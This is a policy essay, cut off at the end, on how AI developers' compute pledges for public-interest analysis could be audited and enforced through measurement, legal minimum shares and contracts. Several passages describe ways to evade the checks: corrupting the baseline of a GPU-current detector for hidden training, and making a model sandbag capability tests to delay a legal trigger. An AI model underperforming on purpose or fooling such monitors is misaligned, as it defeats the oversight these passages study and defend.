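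If the estimate is right, it is good enough for the intended purpose, because a 6% error could not hide a complete failure by a developer that was supposed to cut its capabilities work from 66% of compute to 20%.

How much an auditor's margin of error matters for a compute pledge depends on what the auditor has to measure. Suppose a developer with one million H100-equivalents owes 5% of them, or 50,000, and the 6% margin of error applies to all its compute. If the auditor relies on the developer's own sorting of jobs to find the public's share, the possible error is 60,000 H100-equivalents, so the developer could deliver nothing and still be within the margin.

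If the budget office keeps its own record of the compute it receives, the auditor needs the developer's figures only for the total. A developer that hid 6% of its fleet would then reduce the reported total to 940,000 H100-equivalents and the amount it must provide to 47,000, so the public would lose 3,000. This error is tolerable if the beneficiary keeps its own record, and a pledge should give the beneficiary the means to do so.

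The budget office can count tokens, but it can't easily tell which model produced them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a possible remedy, a cryptographic proof that a response came from a model the provider had committed to beforehand. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the prototype multiplies the cost of a response by 70 to 95. Proving one response in a thousand would add roughly 7% to 10% to the total cost. That might be acceptable when the pledge promises the newest model and the beneficiary suspects it is getting an older one.

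### How to recognize public-interest analysis

Sorting jobs by purpose is the hardest part of the procedure. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition for use in laws or voluntary commitments. Westover and Sheffield want restrictions on capabilities activities to slow AI progress substantially, even if developers relabel their work to avoid the restrictions, and they want reasonable experts to agree on most cases.

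The simplest definition that would do all this counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because it lets developers spend their remaining compute on safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. Their definition excludes narrow safety work and narrow product development, though they would drop either exclusion if it proved too hard to judge. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work. They think it matters little how the definition treats activities that use hardly any compute.

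Their approach to doubtful cases suits a compute pledge if reversed. Under a cap, a doubtful job counts as capabilities work, and under a pledge it should not count toward what the developer owes. In both cases ambiguity counts against the developer, which gives it a reason to keep clear records. Small jobs matter more under a pledge than under a cap, because they are negligible beside a training run but may make up almost all of a 5% pledge.

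Public-interest analysis has no comparable definition. The nearest category comes from a proposal by IFP, a Washington think tank. It says that developers whose automated AI research passes a risk threshold should move resources toward wider use of AI or toward safety and society's resilience. Resilience could include forecasting for a parliament, but it could also include many other kinds of work.

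An auditor might instead look for signs that are easier to check than the purpose of the work, such as a beneficiary outside the company. The log records the account behind each customer's job, so the auditor can match it to a list. But every paying customer is also outside the company, and a developer could set up or fund a friendly institute to receive the compute. The auditor can therefore also check the log's entry on whether results feed into training, because analysis that the developer then trains on partly benefits the developer.

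Published results are another sign of how a developer used its compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* relies on publication so that regulators don't have to tell safety research from capabilities research, which it expects them to find very difficult. If a developer must publish the code and results from its safety compute, it has little reason to use that compute for capabilities research, because it would bear the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Publication would discourage the same misuse of compute meant for public-interest analysis, and it would let anyone score the forecasts later. But companies also publish research that promotes their products. A budget office may need a confidential answer before a vote, so a sensible rule would allow delayed publication. And a published report doesn't show how much compute went into it, which could be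 ten chip-hours or ten thousand.

The third sign is that the developer did not choose the question. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) concedes that the analyses AI companies publish "often answer the lab's questions". In its pilot, three outside research groups designed their own studies of how people use Claude, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analyzed it. This model could work for a pledge, but a developer that picks the groups can still favor those likely to ask questions it is comfortable with. To detect this, an auditor would need a record of the requests the developer refused as well as those it accepted.

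Here is how some likely cases compare.

| Work | Outside beneficiary? | Published? | Question from outside? | Public-interest analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget office costs a wage-insurance bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Election officials check a suspicious video in confidence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bank forecasts its own loan losses | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| University answers a question the developer set | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful |
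| Developer reports on how people use its own product | No | Yes | No | No |

The election officials and the bank give identical answers to all three questions, yet only the officials are doing public-interest analysis. A bank that published house-price forecasts to attract customers would pass every test. An auditor can therefore use the markers to exclude work, but not to confirm that it qualifies. A pledge that names its beneficiaries avoids most of this difficulty, because someone else decides in advance which bodies deserve the compute and the auditor then has to check which account used it and for how long.

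### Why sulfur dioxide is easier to measure

American power plants have worked under a demanding reporting system since the 1990s. Congress created the Acid Rain Program in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. The program capped the plants' combined emissions of sulfur dioxide and let their owners trade allowances, each of which permits one ton. Coal-fired plants must have instruments that sample the gas in the smokestack at least every 15 minutes, and their owners send hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency every quarter. The calculation is simple:

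**pounds of SO₂ per hour = 1.66 × 10⁻⁷ × concentration × gas flow**

A stack that releases 60 million cubic feet an hour at a concentration of 1,000 parts per million emits about 9,960 pounds, or five tons, each hour.

Testers regularly compare the instruments with an independent reference method. When an instrument fails, the owner must fill the gap with substitute values, which become less favorable as more data goes missing. An owner whose emissions exceed its allowances owes $2,000 (adjusted for inflation since 1990) and loses one allowance from a later year for each excess ton. In the program's early years, allowances mostly sold for less than $200, so buying them was far cheaper than paying the penalty, and compliance was close to complete.

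*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes the closest thing to a smokestack monitor for AI chips. Kimpson recorded the electric current that a chip drew over 23.4 hours while it was idle, training a model or running inference, and treated training as the prohibited activity. A detector that had learned only the permitted patterns found all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds.

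The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the same frequency held, a fleet of one million chips would produce more than 100,000 false alarms an hour. The detector also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the detector can miss hidden training without warning, so an inspector would have to supervise the recording.

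Even a perfect detector of this kind could not identify the purpose of a job. An emissions monitor does not need to, because a ton of sulfur dioxide is the same pollutant whatever the plant was powering. A compute pledge does depend on purpose, but the budget office's agents and the developer's automated researchers both run as inference, possibly on the same model, and probably draw much the same current. Testers can also check a gas monitor against a cylinder of known concentration, but there is no comparable standard for public-interest analysis.

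The program's treatment of missing data would be easier to copy. An auditor could count every undocumented chip-hour as the developer's own research, so that gaps in the log would never help the developer meet its pledge.

### What a false report would cost

The power-plant owners faced a fixed penalty for every excess ton. The penalty for publishing a false compute report today is less certain, and its size depends on where the report appears. Dean and Larsen recommend starting with the safety framework that California requires and moving as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They expect that liability to prompt a good deal of checking inside the company, because the chief executive and board would want to be sure they were not signing a false report.

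California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law does not require compute figures, but if a developer put its compute reports into its framework, the state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation for materially false statements about whether it was following the framework. Even if a year's 26 fortnightly reports each counted as a violation, the total would be at most $26 million, about 1% of what a 5% share of compute costs a company of OpenAI's size. The developer may also revise its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. And because the framework deals with catastrophic risk, a pledge of compute for budget forecasts might not belong there.

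Securities law can impose much larger costs. It applies to false statements that would matter to investors, even those buying shares in a private company, but investors generally have to show that the company meant to deceive or was reckless. The standard is stricter for a public offering. Once a registration statement takes effect, buyers can sue the company over a material misstatement in it without proving intent, and directors and underwriters may also be liable. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) was its first step toward a public offering and had not taken effect when it was filed on 26 October. After a listing, the chief executive and chief financial officer must also certify the company's quarterly and annual reports.

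No securities rule specifically requires a company to report how it divides its compute among research, customers and the public. If a company includes such figures in a filing, it is as liable for them as for its other statements there. But the law protects investors, who may gain when a developer moves pledged chips to a more profitable use. Investors can recover damages only for their own losses, and the budget office, which lost the compute, would have no claim unless it owned shares.

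The Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that are likely to mislead consumers about something that affects their choices. It has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, so it could in principle already act against a false compute report on a developer's website. But it would be hard to show that the claim mattered to consumers, since few of them choose a chatbot because its developer supports fiscal forecasting. For a first deceptive claim, the commission usually obtains an order to stop and can seek fines only if the company violates the order. This process is slow compared with the pace at which AI developers compete.

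All of these laws depend on someone finding the falsehood, and employees may be the most likely to find it. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that interviews with whistleblowers, and legal protection for them, might be enough to verify how a developer divides its compute if the penalties were harsh. But none of the three laws currently requires a compute report, so a developer that expects to miss its target can stop publishing one, which is safer than lying.

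## The case for a minimum share set by law

A developer that promises a share of its compute and then quietly provides less generally breaks no law. A statute could change that by setting a minimum share of compute that every developer above a certain size must devote to a stated use. Supporters of such a law also argue that a developer that keeps a costly promise loses ground to competitors that never made one, and that only a rule covering all of them removes this disadvantage.

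### What it costs to keep a promise alone

Anthropic wants a stricter rule in law than the one it follows alone, which illustrates the case for a legal minimum. In November 2026, the company adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one. Its chief executive wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). When Anthropic published figures on its use of compute in September, it wrote that it would expect them to shift if developers coordinated on the pace of AI.

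Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model that gives a rough idea of the time a developer loses. The model follows a developer from the point where AI can automate coding to the point where it outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, with half of all compute going to capabilities research, this takes 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, and the speed of research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it. If the research share stays constant, the number of months T follows from

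**2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83/m, where m = √(research share ÷ 50%)**

Gan works out that halving the research share delays the finish by 4.1 months. The table applies the same formula to some other shares.

| What the developer gives up | Research share | Months to finish | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 18.0 | 0 |
| 5% for public-interest analysis, all from research | 45% | 18.6 | 0.6 |
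| Safety work raised from 5% to 25%, all from research | 30% | 21.0 | 3.0 |
| The AI Futures Project's minimums, described below | 10% | 28.2 | 10.2 |

On these figures, a developer that kept a 5% pledge while its rivals gave nothing would fall less than three weeks behind. Some developers might accept that delay without a law, but few would accept three months, so the argument about rivals is much stronger for large shares than for small ones. A developer could also take the compute from what it uses to serve customers, which would reduce its revenue but not put it behind.

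Amodei believes a company can gain from moving first. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that when he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that this is enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race as well as toward better conduct, and that its best conduct is still inadequate. Amodei himself now asks for legislation.

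An American law would not bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it learns so much from their models. A delay of less than three weeks would use up little of that time, but a ten-month delay would use up most of the year, and the group accepts that the United States might have to speed up again.

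### The AI Futures Project's two minimums

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposal for legal minimums in August 2026, after about a week's work, and called it tentative. *How to pace the US frontier* would have the US government require each frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers. The company would also have to use at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, or donate that compute to AI safety nonprofits. This would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training better models. The proposal aims to slow AI development and sets no share for public-interest analysis.

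The 70% minimum takes compute away from research but lets companies keep earning revenue. A developer could get around it by having a friendly customer generate training data and send it back, or by training on records of its customers' activity. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers. A public-interest share would need the same condition.

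The budget office might benefit somewhat from the 70% minimum even without a share of its own. In Dean and Larsen's example of a developer under no restrictions, 21% of compute serves customers. Raising that to 70% would more than triple the capacity on sale and should push prices down. But the office would still have to pay, and it would have no priority over other customers, such as banks, when capacity ran short.

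The safety minimum would start at around 5%, which the AI Futures Project considers low enough that little would be lost if companies in effect spent it all on capabilities research. Once the rules worked, the government would raise it to perhaps 25%. The group recommends starting a pilot of 5–20% right away. Anthropic spent 6% of its R&D compute on safety in July, half as much as it spent on AI-led research, according to EconoTimes. If R&D takes about 70% of the company's compute, safety gets roughly 4% of the total. The pilot could therefore begin close to Anthropic's current share, while the 25% minimum would be about six times that share.

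The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a fixed percentage provides most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, although time would be more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI systems could do more useful work on safety. In the long run, the group prefers a limit on the risk a company may create each month, as judged by outside assessors.

Still, a percentage is harder to abuse. It applies to every company alike, so a government could not easily use it against a company it disliked, and a bribe to overlook a breach would be easier to detect than a biased risk assessment. This would also matter for public-interest analysis, because an official who could set each developer's share separately could lower it for those whose models produced convenient forecasts.

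### Publication in place of a test for safety

A minimum for safety research gives companies a reason to relabel their ordinary research as safety work. To address this, the AI Futures Project relies on publication rather than a definition like Westover and Sheffield's, because companies know far more about their research than a regulator does and most projects probably serve both purposes. The auditor would only have to check whether the company had published the work, and competitors would share any gain from it.

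Companies would publish the results of every job run on the safety compute. They would also publish the code, apart from exceptions agreed beforehand, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask an outside auditor to let them withhold more. The auditor would see the complete records and make sure anything that advanced capabilities was published.

Requiring too much openness could make the research less useful. A company that had to publish everything would keep its best code away from the safety compute, and its researchers might study systems unlike the ones it uses. The AI Futures Project regards auditing as a competitive alternative. Auditors would check that the work was safety research, estimate how much the company would gain by building the findings into its own models, and adjust the minimum accordingly.

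The same publication requirement would only partly suit public-interest analysis, because it deters only misuses that lose their value when made public. A bank would not want its loan forecasts published, but a developer might use the share for a study showing that a proposed AI licensing law would destroy jobs. Publication would make that study more valuable to the developer, so a public-interest share also needs someone outside the company to choose the questions.

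Donating compute to nonprofits comes closer to what public-interest analysis needs, because the recipient decides what to run. But the developer would still choose the recipient unless the law named eligible bodies or let an independent panel select them. Few nonprofits could use a large share quickly. For example, a quarter of a fleet of one million H100-equivalents is 250,000, which would overwhelm an organization with 50 researchers.

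### A share that begins at a capability score

In a November 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, the pseudonymous ptd made a more modest proposal (*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, 2026). Developers would commit 25% of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and the share would rise after that. If developers don't make this commitment, ptd wants governments to press them to do so. GPT-6 Astra, ptd's comparison model, scores 169, and ptd cites an estimate of 210 for AI that outperforms top experts.

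The 25% figure comes from nuclear power, where, by ptd's reading, safety often makes up 20–30% of a plant's capital cost at the low end. The trigger score of 205 also rests on a nuclear comparison. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points and starts from a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which cost $3–6 billion when the best public model scored 169. At 205, the damage would be about 147 times as large, or $440–880 billion, a range that includes ptd's $700 billion figure for Chernobyl. ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the safety share of a reactor's cost is weak evidence of how much research AI needs.

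ptd also calls the 25% "obviously, not enough", since it would apply only just before AI overtakes the top experts. Dean and Larsen propose something much stricter, a cap of 15% on capabilities work from January 2027. They estimate roughly that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year, and they doubt that a year would suffice. ptd's argument for the weaker demand is that companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent.

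Developers can easily sign a pledge that takes effect only at a certain score, because it requires nothing of them until they reach that score. A developer nearing 205 could then revise a voluntary pledge, as four leading developers have already done with their commitments to pause. Under a statute, the developer could not make that change on its own.

But a developer could still delay the trigger by making its model do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks, which would bring out the hidden ability, and by having AI systems check the developer's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. The law would also have to cover unreleased models, or a developer could reach 205 internally and owe nothing.

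A trigger would at least direct compute to public-interest analysis when the public's need for it was growing. But a budget office that received its first large allocation at a score of 205 would have had no practice in using it. A small share from the start, rising at set scores, would give the office time to train staff and build a forecasting record.

### What a larger safety share buys in Gan's model

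A legal minimum is worth having only if the compute does some good. Gan attempts to quantify this benefit for safety research, using a model that takes most of its risk assumptions from the AI Futures Project's proposal. The model does not estimate the value of public-interest analysis.

The developer in the model divides its compute among capabilities research (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces every later danger. Some danger builds up with each month that a powerful model is in use, and some comes with each increase in capability. The probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is

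**P = 1 − e^(−H)**

where H is the danger accumulated over the whole period. At full speed, Gan sets P at 75%, which makes H about 1.39. Gan then looks for the division of compute that lowers H the most while customers lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months.

A constant safety share taken from customers' compute could rise to about 15% within that limit, leaving customers with 35%. Gan gets slightly better results by using more of the safety compute early, because knowledge gained early reduces more of the danger still to come. With that timing, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, and H falls by almost half. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. Cutting capabilities research as well would improve the result by less than one percentage point.

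These numbers come from a calibrated model, and Gan says they are not estimates of the real probability of catastrophe. The starting figure of 75% and the judgment that precautions could reduce it to 40% both come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan chose to treat that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the beginning, which makes safety research productive in the model. Gan also assumes that half of the usual safety learning would continue with no dedicated compute and that the danger ends when AI reaches its final level.

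The most useful result for a legislator may be Gan's finding that a constant share, fixed before anyone knows how well safety research works, does almost as well as the share a regulator would choose if it did know. This holds within the range of possibilities tested, unless safety work also advances capabilities. That exception is important because the AI Futures Project expects such a spillover, and assumes that its 25% minimum would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent directly on them.

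The result supports writing a percentage into law before the science is settled, but only for safety research. The main unknown for public-interest analysis is how much compute an office can use well, which the model doesn't include. The model's results on timing may not apply either. Safety knowledge accumulates, so early work is useful for longer, whereas a budget office needs most of its compute when it receives bills to analyze. Gan also assumes that regulators can see and enforce the division of compute and that the developer has no aims of its own, which leaves out the problem a binding pledge has to solve.

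### Amodei's principles contain no compute share

On 30 November 2026, Amodei set out five principles for American legislation on frontier AI: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. He did not include a minimum share of compute for safety or for public-interest analysis.

The fifth principle comes closest to a minimum share set by law. In September, Amodei suggested two ways to slow frontier AI development. One was to limit the compute that goes to capabilities research, and the other was to have a government agency block models that cross capability thresholds without matching safety and security measures. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Amodei now prefers the second because he thinks it rewards companies for making models safer, while a compute limit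 only slows them down. Such a threshold might make AI safer, but it would not give a budget office any compute.

Other parts of the plan could make a minimum share easier to enforce, such as a legal right for embedded evaluators to work inside each company. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further in most areas, so California or New York could add a compute share. Mowshowitz agrees for frontier AI, though he would let federal law override the states on some everyday matters such as content labeling. The Trump administration, by contrast, has been trying to curtail state AI laws through an executive order.

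Congress may become more receptive to a legal minimum. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. Any bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Whether current law allows it

The AI Futures Project wrote in a blog post that the US government could already require companies to slow down, with essentially no preparation. A reader disputed this in a comment, arguing that agencies have only the powers Congress has given them and that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps. The comment is not legal scholarship, but it addressed the two statutes a president would most likely try.

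The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict certain transactions during a declared emergency. The Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs, and the reader inferred from this that the justices would reject other novel uses. The Defense Production Act lets a president allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defense. Presidents have used it to increase factory production, and the reader thought a court would object to using it to make data centers do less.

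That objection is weaker against a public-interest share, which would change the work data centers do rather than reduce it. An order to run a public body's jobs before a developer's own looks more like an ordinary allocation. But the president would have to show a link to national defense, which would be easier for checking foreign disinformation during a crisis than for estimating the cost of a wage-insurance bill.

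A new statute would avoid these difficulties, but the reader estimated that it would take four to six years to get from the start of the process to an enforceable rule, including 12 to 24 months for an agency to consult and write the details. If the process started in August 2026, the rule would become enforceable between 2030 and 2032. The AI Futures Project staff's median forecasts for AI that fully automates coding range from 2027 to 2030, so the rule might take effect after the period it was meant for.

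Other readers replied that Congress can move much faster in an emergency, as when it passed major bills within days or weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks and the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. States are also acting, and one reader mentioned New York, which has put oversight of frontier AI inside its Department of Financial Services. Another compared AI auditors with bank examiners, who have a legal right of access. Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily and could withdraw it if the findings became inconvenient. A minimum share would be worth little unless auditors had the same legal right of access as bank examiners.

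### A share of the raisin crop

Even a clear statute might conflict with the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The closest case is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Under a program begun in the 1940s, a committee of growers and others in the industry could order California's raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, which kept supply down and prices up. The committee sold some of these raisins in markets where they wouldn't compete with the rest of the crop and gave others away, to school lunch programs, for example. It demanded 47% of the crop in the 2002–03 season and 30% in the next. Growers were entitled to any profit left over, which was less than the cost of production in the first season and nothing in the second.

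Marvin and Laura Horne refused to hand over any raisins. The government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of about $200,000. Eight of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the requirement was a taking, and five held that the Hornes did not have to pay the fine. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government must pay when it takes personal property such as raisins, just as it must when it takes land, even if the owners might receive a share of the profits.

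A law that made developers give 5% of their compute to public bodies without payment would resemble the raisin program. A developer could point out that the government was taking a fixed share of what its business produces and giving it to others. It could also cite *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Court held that California had taken property by giving union organizers access to farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. After that decision, arguing that a public body would use the chips only part of the time might not be much of a defense.

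The government's best reply is that a required share would limit how developers use their property rather than take it, a distinction Roberts drew. He accepted that a limit on how many raisins growers could sell might cost them as much as the raisin program did, but said the Constitution treats the two differently. Courts usually judge limits on use by a looser test that weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the rule. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, a developer would keep its chips, charge its customers and run its own safety research. That looks more like a limit on use than a taking, although leaving a company only 5% of its compute for everything else would be a very severe limit. Requiring developers to give a budget office free compute is harder to defend on this ground.

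Congress could also pay developers for the compute. Just compensation usually means the market price, which would be about $2.5 billion for 5% of OpenAI's planned 2026 compute spending. A right to buy would still be valuable in a race between developers, when a developer might otherwise refuse to sell at any ordinary price. But the payment would not cover the advantage the developer hoped to gain over its rivals, so the developer would still be tempted to breach its obligation.

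The government could also make the share a condition of something it grants, such as a licence. In 1984 the Court accepted a similar bargain, letting the government disclose health and safety data that pesticide makers had submitted to register their products. The government relied on that case in *Horne*, but Roberts answered that raisins are a healthy snack, not a dangerous pesticide, and that selling them is not a special benefit for which the government may demand something in return. Frontier AI is easier than raisins to compare with pesticides. Licence conditions avoid some of these problems, but they must be connected to the reason for the licence, and the connection between AI safety and fiscal forecasting is not obvious.

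### What health insurers did with a minimum share

American health insurers have operated under a minimum share since 2011. The Affordable Care Act requires them to spend at least 80% of premiums on medical care and quality improvement in the individual and small-group markets, and at least 85% in the large-group market. The calculation, known as the medical loss ratio, is roughly

**(medical claims + quality improvement) ÷ (premiums − taxes and fees)**

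An insurer that falls short must pay the difference back to its customers. If it collects $100 million after taxes and fees in the individual market and its ratio is 76%, it owes $4 million. Insurers paid about $1.1 billion in rebates for the first year. The penalty is automatic, so the customers the rule is meant to protect don't have to sue or prove a loss. A compute law could likewise require developers to add any missing chip-hours to the next month's delivery.

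The law's supporters hoped that insurers would meet the ratio by charging less. An insurer that collects $100 in premiums and pays $70 in claims can reach 80% either by cutting premiums to $87.50 or by letting claims rise to $80. Once it is at the limit, it can even earn more when claims rise, because 20% of a larger premium is a larger sum.

*Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) used the rule's introduction as a natural experiment. Some insurers had been well below the new minimum while others already met it, so the paper compared changes in claims and premiums according to how far below the minimum each insurer had been. Claims rose almost one-for-one with that distance, by 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market, and premiums did not change.

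The ratio was therefore binding, since insurers below the minimum moved toward it and gave up some of their margin. But they did so by spending more, and we can't tell from the result whether patients got better care or insurers bargained less hard with hospitals.

A minimum share set in chip-hours doesn't measure how much useful work the public gets. A developer could meet a 5% minimum with badly tuned software or agents that reason at length before giving a simple answer. If the public's jobs ran at half the usual efficiency, 50,000 H100-equivalents would do the work of 25,000, and the developer's report would still show full compliance. The law should require the developer to run the public's jobs with the same models and software as its best-paying customers' jobs, and let an auditor compare the work done per chip-hour for the two groups.

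The quality-improvement category has caused the most argument. Federal rules count activities designed to improve patients' health in objectively measurable ways. They exclude activities meant mainly to control costs, such as reviewing claims after treatment. Insurers wanted other activities to count too, including fraud prevention. Regulators let them count part of the cost of switching to new diagnosis codes, up to 0.3% of premiums, although the switch was largely a computing project.

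In 2018, the government let insurers claim a flat 0.8% of premiums for quality improvement without itemizing it. A federal court struck down that option in 2021. The following year, regulators tightened the rules after finding that some insurers had counted overheads as quality improvement. Others had paid doctors and hospitals bonuses unrelated to quality to use up premium income they would otherwise have had to refund. A developer short of its minimum could do something similar in December by giving a friendly institute millions of chip-hours it had no use for. Monthly minimums would make that harder.

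These disputes lasted more than a decade even though quality improvement accounts for only about 1% of premiums. Most of the insurers' minimum is paid medical bills, which are easy to count. Under a compute law for public-interest analysis, the entire share would be open to this kind of dispute. The medical loss ratio is therefore a much stronger argument for a law that lists its beneficiaries than for one that lets developers decide what serves the public.

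The insurers' timetable would also have to change. Insurers owe rebates by the end of September of the following year. Under the same deadline, a budget office that lost its compute in January 2027 would wait until September 2028 for a remedy. Regulators also generally average the ratio over three years, which protects an insurer from one bad flu season but would let a developer withhold compute in the most competitive year of the race and make up the average later.

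## The case for contracts and charters that someone can enforce in court

A developer could make its compute pledge binding this month by signing a contract. If it later withheld the compute, the other party could take it to court without waiting for Congress to pass a law or a regulator to act. Developers already sign such contracts to secure their own compute. As part of its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, according to ITPro's *Microsoft gives OpenAI restructuring plans the green light*. A parliament's budget office with a similar contract would not have to rely on a developer's goodwill for compute, just as Microsoft does not have to rely on OpenAI's goodwill for that money.

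A company can also write public duties into its charter or accept them in an agreement with a state attorney general, and OpenAI has done both.

### What makes a promise enforceable

American courts generally enforce a promise only if the person who made it received something in return, which lawyers call consideration. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured, but it asked for nothing in return and the pledge had no other party, so it was not a contract. Courts make an exception when someone reasonably relied on a promise and suffered a loss as a result. A budget office that had hired analysts to use the promised compute might recover their wages this way, but probably not the compute. A few states also enforce pledges to charities without proof that the charity relied on them.

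What the office gives in return doesn't have to be worth as much as the compute, though a court may treat a token dollar as a sham. The office could pay for electricity or give the developer a scored record of its models' forecasts. A government could offer much more as a large customer.

The contract also has to make clear who can sue. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), residents of East Los Angeles sued companies that had taken federal money in return for promises to train and hire local unemployed people. The California Supreme Court ruled that the residents had no right to sue under the contracts, even though they would have benefited from them, because the contracts sent disputes to a government official and refunds to the government. If a developer signed a compute contract with a finance ministry "for the public's benefit", the budget office might also be unable to sue, so it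 should be a party to the contract.

Vague terms also invite disputes, as Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI shows. Musk, an early donor, argued that OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose of the donations. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the money came without conditions, according to The Decoder (2026), and Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they argued the gifts weren't specific enough to create a charitable trust. The jury never reached that question because it found in May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and the judge dismissed the claims, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal.

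A contract that requires monthly deliveries of compute would reduce both problems. Anyone can count the hours missing from a given month, and each missed delivery generally starts a new deadline for suing.

### What a breach would cost

Courts usually award enough money to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had performed, which may be too little to deter a developer in a race. Suppose a contract provides 50,000 H100-equivalents free, or 36 million H100-hours in a 30-day month, and similar compute sells for $3 an hour. If the developer delivers nothing that month, the office can recover about $108 million. But if race pressure makes those hours worth $10 each to the developer, it gains $360 million by keeping them, so it profits from breach even if it is certain to lose in court.

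The parties could agree in advance on higher damages. If damages were set at four times the market price, the developer would owe $432 million for the month, and it would expect to profit from a breach only if it thought its chance of having to pay was below 83%.

But a court might refuse to enforce that sum. American courts generally enforce an agreed sum if it reasonably estimates a loss that is hard to measure, but not if it is meant to punish. For most business contracts in California, the objecting party must show that the sum was unreasonable when the contract was signed. English courts are more lenient and ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest in performance. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who had overstayed a free two-hour parking limit by 56 minutes. The operator had lost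 almost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in freeing spaces for other drivers.

The budget office could argue that its loss is hard to measure because nobody sells an independent costing of a bill the week before a vote. Even so, if the damages were set at a multiple chosen to wipe out the developer's gain, an American court might treat them as a penalty. It would be safer to base the damages on the highest price the developer charged any customer for similar compute that month, plus the office's own costs. That price should rise as compute becomes scarce, although it may still be less than the developer gains by keeping the chips.

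Courts occasionally make a party that breaks an agreement give up part of its gain as well as pay for the loss. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), Nebraska had used more river water than its agreement with its neighbors allowed. Kansas had lost $3.7 million, but the water was worth more than that on Nebraska's farms, so Nebraska could have paid for the loss and still profited. The US Supreme Court ordered it to pay a further $1.8 million. A developer that keeps pledged chips is in much the same position as Nebraska, because it can gain more from using them than it would owe for the loss. But the case concerned an agreement between states that Congress had approved, and courts rarely award part of the gain in ordinary contract disputes.

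The office needs the compute most, and a court can order a party to perform a contract if money would be an inadequate remedy. Courts normally won't do this for something the buyer could get elsewhere. But in *Sky Petroleum v VIP Petroleum* (1974), an English judge stopped a supplier from cutting off a chain of filling stations because the oil crisis had left them with little prospect of finding other petrol. Pledged compute could meet the same test in a race, particularly if only one developer has the model that the contract promises.

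Judges are also reluctant to order anything they would have to supervise for years. In 1997, the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket stay open for the remaining 19 years of its lease. An order to deliver a fixed number of chip-hours should be easier to supervise than an order to run a shop, since an auditor could tell the court each month whether the developer had delivered them.

### AstraZeneca's "best reasonable efforts"

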